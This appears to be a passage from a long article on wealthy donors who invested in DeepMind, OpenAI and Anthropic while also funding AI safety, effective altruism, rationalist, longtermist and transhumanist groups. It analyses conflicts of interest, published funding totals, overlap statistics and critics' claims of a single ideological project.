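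In early December 2026, Buterin published an essay about AI companies. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reports that he was answering Scott Alexander, who had criticized a proposal that AI workers worried about safety should resign and speak out. Alexander preferred to keep these workers inside the leading companies and strengthen those companies' position. Buterin criticized a version of this called Plan C, in which a supposedly safe company gets far ahead, stops its rivals worldwide, solves the remaining safety problems in private and then shares the benefits. He argued that if several companies followed this plan, each would see the others as a threat, leading to an arms race. He wanted publicly available models, many separate defences and international oversight.

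Buterin, a former Thiel fellow, shares Thiel's fear that AI safety will become an excuse for worldwide control, but he also shares MIRI's concern about the danger of AI itself. Thiel mainly fears regulators, while Buterin distrusts private companies just as much and has considered a global limit on computing power, which Thiel would probably call tyranny.

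## The donors as investors in AI companies

Buterin distrusts plans that depend on one supposedly safe AI company. Most of the other main donors have helped start or finance such companies, so they have paid for both the development of advanced AI and groups that study its dangers.

| Company | Donor | Date | Amount | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Thiel's Founders Fund | 2010–11 | Reportedly £1.4 million at first | Google bought the company in 2014 |
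| DeepMind | Tallinn, Musk | Before 2014 | Not public | Google bought the company in 2014 |
| OpenAI | Musk | From 2015 | Less than $45 million, by OpenAI's account | No shares; Musk left the board in 2018 |
| OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | 2017 | $30 million over three years | No shares; a board seat until 2021 |
| Anthropic | Tallinn, Moskovitz | 2021 | Parts of a $124 million round | Tallinn kept a large stake; Moskovitz and Tuna moved theirs to a nonprofit in 2025 |
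| Anthropic | FTX | 2022 | $500 million | FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it received this money, so those two entries are gifts. The others are investments.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's three founders, approached Thiel at the 2010 Singularity Summit, which he was helping to fund. He became the company's most important early investor. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey credits Yudkowsky, whose institute was devoted to making AI safe, with helping to connect DeepMind to Thiel.

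Tallinn, who was also supporting Yudkowsky's institute, invested in DeepMind and joined its board. Musk said in 2014 that he had invested in AI companies mainly to keep an eye on the technology, not to earn a return.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. It promised to set up an ethics board as part of the deal but never published the members' names. The early investors got cash for their shares, and any say they had in the company passed to Google.

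### OpenAI

Musk feared that Google would control the most powerful AI. In December 2015 he, Altman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit rival, with pledges of $1 billion from a group that included Thiel. Hagey traces the idea for OpenAI partly to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together about an eighth of the amount pledged. Musk later started a competing company and sued OpenAI over its turn towards profit.

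Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI was eight times as large as the one it made to MIRI later that year. According to *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI and less from the money. Karnofsky, then its executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

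Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to one of the few companies that employed top researchers and were openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought such companies would largely determine whether safety research became a respectable career. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organization working only on reducing risk. Its judgment of OpenAI's importance has held up well.

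At its launch, OpenAI stressed spreading AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had published statements closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us".

Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, but it did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the technical advisers it had largely relied on when it ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading groups.

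Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, became a director the same year. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed Altman. He returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat.

### Anthropic

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI because they thought it was not careful enough, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led the first investment round that May, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn has since said that the founders could easily have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He thinks they didn't want investors' hopes of profit to play a big part in their early strategy.

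Tallinn worried that investing in Anthropic would signal approval, so he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI at about the time of the round. In 2023 he said that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation". Wei Dai, a cryptographer who shares many of Tallinn's worries, declined an invitation to invest in the same round. He did not want to suggest that the world needed another AI laboratory, and thought Anthropic had invited rationalists and effective altruists partly to gain their implicit endorsement.

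FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, four times the total of the first round, but received non-voting shares. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX's stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying customers, but that sum covered only about two-thirds of the shares. The estate sold the rest later in 2024 for about $450 million. It had owned 7.84 percent of Anthropic. Even if new share issues had since halved that percentage, the stake would have been worth about $59 billion in November 2026 had the estate kept it.

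Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, invested much later, as one of the lead investors in the $30 billion round that Anthropic announced in February 2026. By then Thiel was lecturing against people who wanted to restrain AI. Anthropic was growing fast, and the firm could have invested for purely commercial reasons.

### The listing and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the opening sale price as $83 a share and the total raised, including a private sale, as $107.3 billion. At that price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. By the end of the week it was worth $1.6 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026).

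Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledge at $112 billion. Kanchwala (2026), in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth*, estimates that each founder owns about 240 million shares, or 1.68 billion among the seven, and notes that the pledges are not binding. At $83 a share, their holdings are worth $139 billion, the total that Varghese (2026) gives in *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?*, and 80 percent of that is about $112 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of the pledge by about $1.3 billion.

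The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own, which gives its 5,300 staff a strong reason to donate. Most of this money is not available yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

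Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Berger forecasts a similar amount, about $40 billion, and according to Stan compared it to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. Both forecasts look optimistic if the new donors behave like ordinary foundations. If the co-founders and the company's fund each spent 5 percent of their pledged wealth a year, they would give about $9 billion in total. The rest would have to come from faster spending, employees, or fortunes made at other companies. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to feel unusual urgency but told Pollard that few technology executives have ever "managed to empty the safe".

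The prospect of this money is already affecting decisions. Reid cites Ransohoff's forecast to explain why Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures are spending more on malaria now, before new donors arrive. Charities for poor households and for wild animals are preparing for gifts. Early signs of what the founders will support are mixed. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalls that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students, they discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. But the US Treasury secretary said after the listing that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children, which is not a typical choice for an effective altruist.

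### How a share price changes a budget

Suppose a foundation owns $1 billion of ordinary investments and $100 million of shares in an AI company. It spends 5 percent of its assets each year, roughly the minimum American law requires of a private foundation.

| Situation | Ordinary investments | AI shares | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $1 billion | $100 million | $55 million |
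| AI shares rise tenfold | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| AI shares then fall by half | $1 billion | $500 million | $75 million |

The AI shares start as only 9 percent of the foundation's assets, but their rise nearly doubles its budget. After the rise they make up half of its assets, so when their price halves, the budget falls by a quarter. If the foundation has promised grants based on the higher budget, it has to find the missing $25 million elsewhere or break some of those promises. If it can't sell the AI shares yet, it must pay for all its grants out of its ordinary investments.

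Tallinn considers it an advantage that his budget depends on AI's success. He has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". His shares will be worth less if AI progress stalls, but the world will then need less safety work, and if progress speeds up he will have more to give when the need is greatest. *Forbes* put his fortune at more than $20 billion after the listing, nearly 400 times what he gave in 2024.

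The argument works only if Tallinn's investment does little to speed up AI, since otherwise he is adding to the danger he wants to insure against. The money must also arrive in time. Tallinn has said that a shortage of easily sold assets was one of the limits on his grants, and by the time he can sell his shares, it may be too late for some projects to do the most good.

### Influence over safety

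Most of the donors who worried about AI risk hoped that their money would give them some influence over the companies. Open Philanthropy recorded this reason before the results were known. Moskovitz attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) excerpts a *New York Times* article in which Moskovitz says that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing".

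Funders outside these movements have also tried to influence AI companies by investing in them. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes how the Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation spent $7.5 million on Anthropic shares from FTX's estate, hoping to have a say in how the company develops AI. None of the three is part of the TESCREAL bundle, so donors evidently don't have to share the founders' vision of the future to invest in an AI company.

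The donors could easily lose this influence, however. At DeepMind it ended with the sale to Google. At OpenAI, Open Philanthropy's former analyst had a vote on the board's most important decision, but it was reversed within a week. At Anthropic, the first investors' money was soon small compared with the $4 billion from Amazon and at least $2.5 billion from Google. By 2023 Tallinn thought he had failed as an investor in AI. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz told a newspaper that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which suggests that the early backers had little control over the pace of the work.

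Defenders of the OpenAI grant say that the board seat led to improvements they cannot describe because of confidentiality agreements. That may be true, and one director's influence is always hard to isolate. But the donors have offered little that outsiders can check, so there is much stronger evidence that they wanted influence than that they got it.

### A wish to build advanced AI

Proponents of the single-project view can interpret the same record differently. Within about 11 years, a small and overlapping group of people helped finance three of the world's leading AI companies. OpenAI's founders wanted a rival to Google, which owned DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI. Safety was part of the appeal of both newer companies, and both added to the competition. Open Philanthropy, which wanted advanced AI to arrive safely, wrote in 2017 that it expected AI progress to be good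 for society on the whole, despite its risks.

The donors reply that the companies would have existed anyway. One defender of the OpenAI grant, who had reviewed the correspondence with Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the $30 million, but would probably have turned to profit-seeking investors sooner. Tallinn makes a similar argument about Anthropic.

This reply is probably right that the companies would have existed anyway, but money can matter in other ways. Extra money lets a laboratory run more experiments before it must show results. A respected investor also brings a reputation for responsibility, which may help a new company hire researchers who would not work for an ordinary start-up. Tallinn concedes that having "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit at first. He also accepts as fair the criticism of his policy that investors who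 each reason that somebody else would pay can together finance the technology they fear.

The donors invested for different reasons, and a shared wish to build AI doesn't explain all the investments. Thiel wanted faster progress, while Musk wanted a counterweight to Google. Tallinn invested while unsure whether anyone should be doing this work, and in October 2025 he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Someone whose main aim was to see the technology built soon would be unlikely to sign such a call, and a ban could cost Tallinn a large part of his fortune. Most of these investors do seem to have agreed that if people were going to build advanced AI, it was better to have builders they trusted in the lead.

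### A financial interest in the companies

Some effective altruists have warned that their movement now has a conflict of interest. People who expect large donations from Anthropic's staff and investors may hesitate to criticize the company, may criticize OpenAI more harshly, or may favour policies that suit Anthropic. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects more broadly that the IPO has made many employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to them into billionaires and multimillionaires.

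The personal ties are closer than in most fields. Karnofsky, who once directed Open Philanthropy's giving, now works for Anthropic and is married to its president. METR, which tests models from Anthropic and other companies, has received millions of dollars through SFF, mostly from a man whose fortune depends heavily on Anthropic's share price. A company's financial auditor could not normally accept such an arrangement, though none of this proves that METR's findings are biased.

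Moskovitz and Tuna have gone furthest to separate their investments from their grants. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether it funds AI safety groups. If it does, a rise in Anthropic's share price would still increase the money available to those groups.

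In October 2026, Coefficient Giving committed to donating any shares it receives from investing in AI and biosecurity companies directly to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). The commitment is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy "credibly independent", since by default neither it nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies. The gift will produce no cash for some time, and its eventual value is uncertain. The announcement concerns future shares and does not mention the couple's existing stake in Anthropic.

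A malaria charity is a sensible recipient for the shares because it has no role in regulating or testing AI. A weak indirect interest remains, though it is a much smaller temptation than owning the shares. Coefficient Giving has supported the charity for 15 years, and if the shares become very valuable, the charity will need less of that support and Coefficient Giving could spend more on other causes.

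Tallinn has not separated his holdings from his grants in this way. He defends his policy on the grounds that he uses the profits for AI safety. He and Moskovitz funded PauseAI's campaign for a halt in 2026, which would hurt Anthropic if it succeeded. This shows that owning AI shares does not force a donor to protect the companies.

The example of Tallinn and Moskovitz is weaker evidence about the next group of donors. Both men were rich before they invested in Anthropic, while many of its employees will owe their entire fortunes to the company and presumably believe in its work. These employees are unlikely to spend much on a campaign to halt that work. The field's opinions could become more favourable to Anthropic even if no researcher changed an opinion to please these donors, because groups that want to make AI companies safer could grow much faster than groups that want to stop them.

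## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Tallinn, Moskovitz and Tuna have given to organizations in all five movements. Buterin has too, if FLI counts as a longtermist organization as well as an AI safety one. Thiel, Bankman-Fried and Musk each supported fewer of the movements.

The table lists each recipient under one movement, according to its main work, with MIRI and FLI under AI safety. The amounts are rough and include some pledges and matching offers, but not shares in AI companies.

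| Donor | Transhumanism | Rationalist community | Effective altruism | Longtermism | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | Up to $3.5 million, mostly conditional (2006) | Hundreds of thousands to Leverage Research (from about 2011) | None found | None found | $1.6 million (2005 to about 2015) |
| Tallinn, including SFF | $2.1 million (2019–26) | $11.7 million (2019–26) | $3.2 million (2019–26) | At least $10 million (2019–26) | More than $50 million (2010–26) |
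| Moskovitz and Tuna | $2.0 million (2026) | At least $10.5 million (2022–26) | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 alone | Up to £13.4 million (2018) | More than $250 million (2015–26) |
| Bankman-Fried | None found | About $4 million (2022) | $34 million (2022) | About $50 million (2022) | $20 million (2022) |
| Buterin | At least $2.4 million (2018–21) | $1 million (2023) | $50–54 million (2021) | None apart from FLI | $5.4 million to MIRI (2017–21); tokens worth $665 million on paper to FLI (2021) |
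| Musk | None found | None directly | None directly | None directly | $10 million pledged (2015) |
| Jed McCaleb | None found | $1.1 million (2020–23) | $51,000 (2020–21) | $147,000 (2020–21) | About $1.1 million (2014–21) |

Most of Tallinn's and McCaleb's figures are sums of entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations. The longtermist figure for Moskovitz and Tuna is a single grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Future of Humanity Institute, and much of it depended on the institute finding people to hire. Bankman-Fried's row follows the Future Fund's categories, so Lightcone's money may appear in it twice. Recipients later returned a large part of the row's total.

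Some entries depend on how one classifies MIRI. Moving it to the rationalist column would leave Thiel with no gifts to AI safety and raise Buterin's rationalist giving from $1 million to $6.4 million.

### Which movements share money

A donor who gives $50 million to one movement and $1 million to another has done little to link them. A simple way to account for this is to count only the smaller of each donor's two amounts, here $1 million, and add these up across all donors.

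| Pair of movements | Donors to both | Money shared, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism and AI safety | 5 | $320 million |
| Effective altruism and longtermism | 4 | $55 million |
| Longtermism and AI safety | 4 | $50 million |
| Rationalist community and AI safety | 6 | $30 million |
| Rationalist community and longtermism | 4 | $25 million |
| Rationalist community and effective altruism | 5 | $20 million |
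| Transhumanism and AI safety | 4 | $7 million |
| Transhumanism and effective altruism | 3 | $6 million |
| Transhumanism and the rationalist community | 4 | $5 million |
| Transhumanism and longtermism | 2 | $4 million |

The four pairs that include transhumanism come last, and would still come last if unrecorded gifts doubled their figures. Transhumanism is the oldest of the five movements, and Gebru and Torres say the others descend from it, but these donors have given it very little.

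The $320 million at the top should be read with more caution because nearly all of it comes from donors who supported both AI safety and GiveWell's health charities. Without those charities, the figure falls to about $23 million, plus whatever Coefficient Giving has spent on effective altruism's own organizations.

None of the donors appears to have given to an organization that calls itself cosmist or extropian, two of the seven ideologies in the acronym. The closest case is Ben Goertzel, the cosmist who became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007, while Thiel was funding it. Goertzel also received money from Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that a charity of Epstein's had given $20,000 in 2011 to Humanity Plus, formerly the World Transhumanist Association, and that, according to Goertzel's résumé, the charity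 had also paid $100,000 towards his salary. Goertzel told the newspaper that he did not want to talk about Epstein and found the reports about him disturbing.

The overlap has also changed over time. From 2005 to about 2012, it came mainly from Thiel, who funded both transhumanist groups and the Singularity Institute. Open Philanthropy then became the largest donor, funding both AI safety and effective altruism. Shared funders gave transhumanist groups almost nothing from then until Buterin's gift to the SENS Research Foundation in 2018. Longtermism received large sums of its own only from around 2018 to 2022, and much of that funding ended when FTX collapsed. SFF has modestly revived funding for transhumanist groups since 2025.

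SFF's records show part of this change within a single grant process. In 2019 it recommended $1.8 million in two rounds.

| Movement | Share of SFF's 2019 rounds | Share of SFF's 2026 main round |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalist community | 29% | 6% |
| AI safety | About 20% | About 75% |
| Effective altruism | 18% | Little more than 1% |
| Transhumanism | 9% | 5% |

The 2026 round was many times larger, so the rationalist groups received no less money than before. But Tallinn's extra money went overwhelmingly to AI safety.

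### Smaller donors

Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency network Stellar, has given to four of the five movements. He joined four SFF rounds in 2020 and 2021 and contributed between $243,000 and $250,000 to each, which suggests that he set aside a fixed sum and let SFF's process divide it. His $30,000 for 80,000 Hours is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks about effective altruism. The $500,000 he gave MIRI in 2014 and the $1 million he gave Lightcone in 2023 are better evidence of his views because he chose those recipients himself.

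Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, is easier to miss. In 2019 Open Philanthropy announced that he would help pay for some of its longtermist grants. He provided about $1.46 million of its $7.7 million grant to MIRI in 2020, but MIRI does not name him among its contributors and seems to credit the whole grant to Open Philanthropy. He is probably a shared funder, because the partnership covered more than AI safety, though the MIRI gift alone would not make him one.

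The Casey and Family Foundation counts as a shared funder on a small scale, having given $500,000 to Lightcone in 2021 and $60,000 to MIRI. Blake Borgeson, a biotechnology entrepreneur, gave MIRI about $510,000 and added $400,000 to a 2024 SFF round for devices that would let AI chips enforce limits on their own use, but he does not count because both gifts were for AI safety. Martine Rothblatt, who founded the transhumanist Terasem Movement, gave MIRI $25,000, a rare case of a leading transhumanist funding an AI safety group.

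Several of these donors also fund the Topos Institute, a mathematical research organization outside the five movements. Topos thanks Tallinn, McCaleb and Borgeson as major donors, and Moskovitz gave it $219,000 in 2026. Tallinn's listed amounts for Topos since 2020, including matching pledges, total about $3.0 million, more than he has given to all the transhumanist groups together. The donors seem to share a taste for unusual technical research as well as an interest in AI, and a count limited to the movements in the acronym would leave that out.

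### Published totals

Critics of the AI safety movement have published much larger totals, which differ mainly because they count different things.

| Source | Date | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture | 2023 | $500 million | Effective altruist funding for work on AI and extinction since 2014 |
| Weiss-Blatt, revised | Later | About $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion | Two earlier totals plus FLI's $665 million |
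| David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser | November 2025 | $1 billion | Weiss-Blatt's research, which Sacks presented as a publicity campaign |
| Weiss-Blatt | October 2026 | $2.879 billion | Past grants, recommendations and projected commitments |
| Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group | 2026 | $5.9 billion spent, $37.8 billion pledged | A network of donors around Coefficient Giving |

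Weiss-Blatt gave the first figure in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's debate about AI. In a later post, copied on the bookmark page *Test Information Space*, she explained that the data behind the totals of $500 million and $883 million left out FLI. Adding FLI's $665 million brought both totals above $1 billion.

The $665 million is the paper value of Buterin's memecoin tokens. Counting only the roughly $396 million that FLI had left after its losses would make the two totals about $0.9 billion and $1.3 billion, so whether the first exceeds $1 billion depends on how the tokens are valued.

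Sacks used the research to make a political accusation. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI and called its funding "propaganda money". But the billion that Weiss-Blatt counted covered efforts to study or reduce the risk of extinction as well as to publicize it, so a grant for a mathematician's salary counts towards the total in the same way as one for advertising.

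Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, and a single comparison can't show that American opinion changed when the grants arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realize its benefits.

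By the time The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the dispute in April, Sacks had left the White House and started his own political fund for AI. Coefficient Giving declined to comment, and Tallinn did not respond.

Coefficient Giving accounts for about $2.04 billion, or about 71 percent, of the $2.879 billion in Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map. Its first-place ranking seems right, since every other record also shows Moskovitz and Tuna as the largest donors to AI safety. The dollar amount is harder to interpret because it includes projected commitments. The award to Resolution alone would add $108 million to a total, or $160 million if the conditional part is counted.

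Anyone adding up these records could also count the same money twice in several ways:

- **Two organizers.** SFF's total of $21.29 million for late 2023 includes $9.62 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organized. Tallinn was the largest funder of both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains in its notes that it credited some of the overlapping money to Lightspeed in one total and to itself or a sister company in another.
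- **A recipient that becomes a donor.** FLI paid for about $2.5 million of the grants SFF recommended in its late 2023 and 2024 rounds. If FLI's income from Buterin is already in the total, adding SFF's whole list counts that $2.5 million again.
- **A fund in the middle.** Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund about $2.8 million through SFF, and that fund appears on MIRI's donor list with $788,994. Some of Tallinn's money may therefore be in both places.

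These examples are small compared with $2.879 billion, and they don't show that Weiss-Blatt made any of these mistakes. The risk of counting the same money twice is much larger for the $372.7 million that FLI granted in 2022, mostly from Buterin's gift. A total that includes both the gift and the later spending of the charities FLI set up could be too high by hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Bull Moose Project's figures are the least useful for measuring support for AI safety. Its $5.9 billion total is more than Coefficient Giving had reported directing to all causes, including malaria, by November 2025. According to the *New York Post*'s account of the study, $611 million went to political candidates, "dark money" groups (which don't disclose their donors) and AI safety organizations. The other 90 percent presumably went elsewhere. The blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is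 Brewing* calls the newspaper's account deceptive, which is fair given these numbers.

Each of these five totals would be more reliable if it included only money that donors had actually paid, counted that money once, and listed it under the person whose fortune it came from.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two donors with no common purpose will sometimes fund the same organization by chance. Suppose one donor picks a of N organizations at random and another picks b. Each of the second donor's picks has an a/N chance of matching one of the first donor's, so they will share ab/N organizations on average. If both pick 20 out of 100, the average is 4 (20 × 20 ÷ 100). The number shared will be between 1 and 7 more than 97 percent of the time, so an overlap of 12 would need some other explanation.

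Whether two funders' choices overlap more than they would by chance depends heavily on how many organizations they could have chosen from, and nobody knows that number. Thiel and Buterin are a good test because they chose separately. The sources list about 15 organizations that Thiel has supported and eight that Buterin has. Three are on both lists: MIRI, the Methuselah Foundation and the SENS Research Foundation.

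| Organizations to choose from (N) | Expected overlap, 20 and 20 recipients | Expected overlap, 15 and 8 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Whether the overlap between Thiel's and Buterin's funding exceeds chance depends on how many organizations they were choosing from. The overlap is exactly what chance would produce if there were 40, and 25 times that if there were 1,000. Neither man was choosing from all of the more than one million charities in the United States, and using that number would make any overlap look coordinated.

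Limiting N to futurist groups also means reducing the other two numbers, because the pool would no longer include recipients such as the Committee to Protect Journalists or an appeal for Ukraine. In a pool of 40 futurist groups, only about eight of Thiel's recipients and five of Buterin's would remain, so the expected overlap is 1 (8 × 5 ÷ 40). The actual overlap is 3. Chance would account for all three shared recipients only if there were about 13 such groups, which is too few for 2021, when Buterin made his largest gifts, though not absurd for 2006. The overlap therefore probably reflects a shared interest in ageing and AI, as both men's statements suggest.

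Two donors can fund many of the same organizations without sharing a philosophy if they agree about which ones are well run. Suppose that only 25 of 100 organizations are well run and that both donors can tell which. If each picks 20 of those 25 at random, they will share 16 on average, compared with 4 if each picked 20 at random from all 100.

SFF's rounds show the problem with a pool that contains only groups that received money. In the first half of 2020, Tallinn funded 13 recipients and McCaleb funded ten, nine of them the same, for a total of 14 groups. Any 13 and ten recipients drawn from a pool of 14 must have at least nine in common, so comparing the actual overlap with the 9.3 that the formula gives for N = 14 could never have shown anything unusual. If the pool had contained 50 groups, the overlap expected by chance would have been 2.6.

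The same problem affects the 2026 round, in which Tallinn funded all 115 entries and Moskovitz funded 70 of them. It also affects the table of movements, which has only five columns, so any two donors who each support four movements must have at least three in common. The amounts and dates in the cells are much better evidence than the number of filled cells.

The formula also assumes that donors choose independently, which is less and less true. In 2026 Lightcone Infrastructure, which both Tallinn and Moskovitz support, opened a platform called Lightcone Commons, where donors can see the same applications and nearly all the same evaluations. Both men are among its first funders. When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one is giving $30 million and the other $10 million, the first would pay $300,000 of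 a $400,000 grant and the second would pay $100,000.

Oliver Habryka's team designed the platform to address donors' incentive to go last. A donor who waits for somebody else to pay for a good project can keep the money for other things. Both donors' names appear in the public record because they used the platform. Without it, one of them might have paid the whole $400,000, and the record would have shown no overlap even though they agreed. Records of shared giving will therefore probably show more overlap from 2026 onwards, even if the donors agree no more than before.

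## One ideological project or pragmatic giving

Critics and defenders of these movements mostly agree that a few donors funded several of them at once. They disagree about the donors' reasons, and the critics disagree among themselves about what the donors want.

### The case for a single project

According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of their paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies has motivated much funding and research aimed at creating AGI. They also point out that some people, such as Bostrom, belonged to several of the movements. Both points could be true even if donors did not coordinate their gifts, since people with the same hopes might independently fund the same things.

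*How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) focuses more on how money promotes ideas. Crary reverses the usual history, in which longtermism grew out of effective altruism. Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill named their movement. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. In Crary's account, effective altruists owe their skill at fundraising to these connections, and billionaires later paid for institutes whose researchers made old transhumanist hopes academically respectable. The institutes' prestige then helped the ideas reach governments. Crary describes this as a story of how money gives "immensely damaging ideas a foothold with the public", and wants to keep private money out of journalism, politics and education.

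The dates show that Ord knew people in AI circles before effective altruism had a name, but not that he took up global poverty because of AI. Crary's examples of the funding, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and FLI, are also awkward, because FLI campaigns against the companies it is supposed to be helping. Crary answers that people who warn of extinction still rank AGI above present injustice, and so draw attention away from the harm AI companies already do. That may be true, but donors could have this effect without intending it.

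Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, makes a more detailed argument and reaches a harsher conclusion, that effective altruism is "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, traces the change in four steps:

1. By the late 1990s, some transhumanists found the extropians' radical libertarianism a liability. They wanted academics and governments to take them seriously.
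2. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised the movement to concentrate on safety and fairness and to accept a role for government.
3. In 2003 Bostrom argued in "Astronomical Waste" that settling space one second sooner could add more than 10<sup>29</sup> human lives. He thought preventing extinction mattered even more, because extinction would cost humanity its whole future.
4. Effective altruists asked donors to care about poor people in distant countries, and later asked them to extend the same concern to people in the distant future.

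Gleiberman calls the new emphasis on danger "inoculation", meaning that people admit their project's faults early to protect it from attack. On this account, the programme suited the donors' investments in AI, biotechnology, cryptocurrency and prediction markets as well as the founders' beliefs. Gleiberman invites readers to compare the extropians' goals with the projects that the FTX Future Fund promoted. The goals partly match, since the fund backed forecasting and recovery from catastrophe, but it seems to have given little or nothing to life extension or human enhancement.

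This history shows convincingly that longtermists inherited ideas from transhumanists. But the Trojan horse claim also implies that people hid their purpose, and there is less evidence of that. Bostrom published his argument, and 80,000 Hours openly ranks work on AI highest. Many effective altruists may simply have found the argument persuasive. Gleiberman also wrote that effective altruists considered a halt to AGI wrong-headed. Many did in early 2023, but Tallinn's and Moskovitz's gifts to PauseAI don't fit that description.

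Critics on the political right also say a few rich people are steering the debate about AI, but they object for different reasons. Gebru and Torres object that the donors want to build AGI, while David Sacks objects that they are frightening the public away from a valuable technology. Both sides cite Buterin's donation to FLI, although its size is not evidence for either view of its purpose. Crary describes it as funding for an ideology that protects AI companies, while Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose research Sacks relied on, counts it toward the total spent promoting fear of extinction.

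### The case for separate reasons

Writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan nonetheless concedes part of the critics' case. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and equal laws. Shared premises make it possible for the two sides to argue, but don't make them allies. Donors can likewise agree that AI is enormously important and fund opposite policies.

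Brennan also defends Open Philanthropy's practice of dividing its money between helping present and future people. Someone picking apples does better to take the low ones from many trees than to strip the tree with the most fruit. Similarly, a donor who cares mainly about the far future may run out of good longtermist grants and find that malaria nets are the best use of the next dollar.

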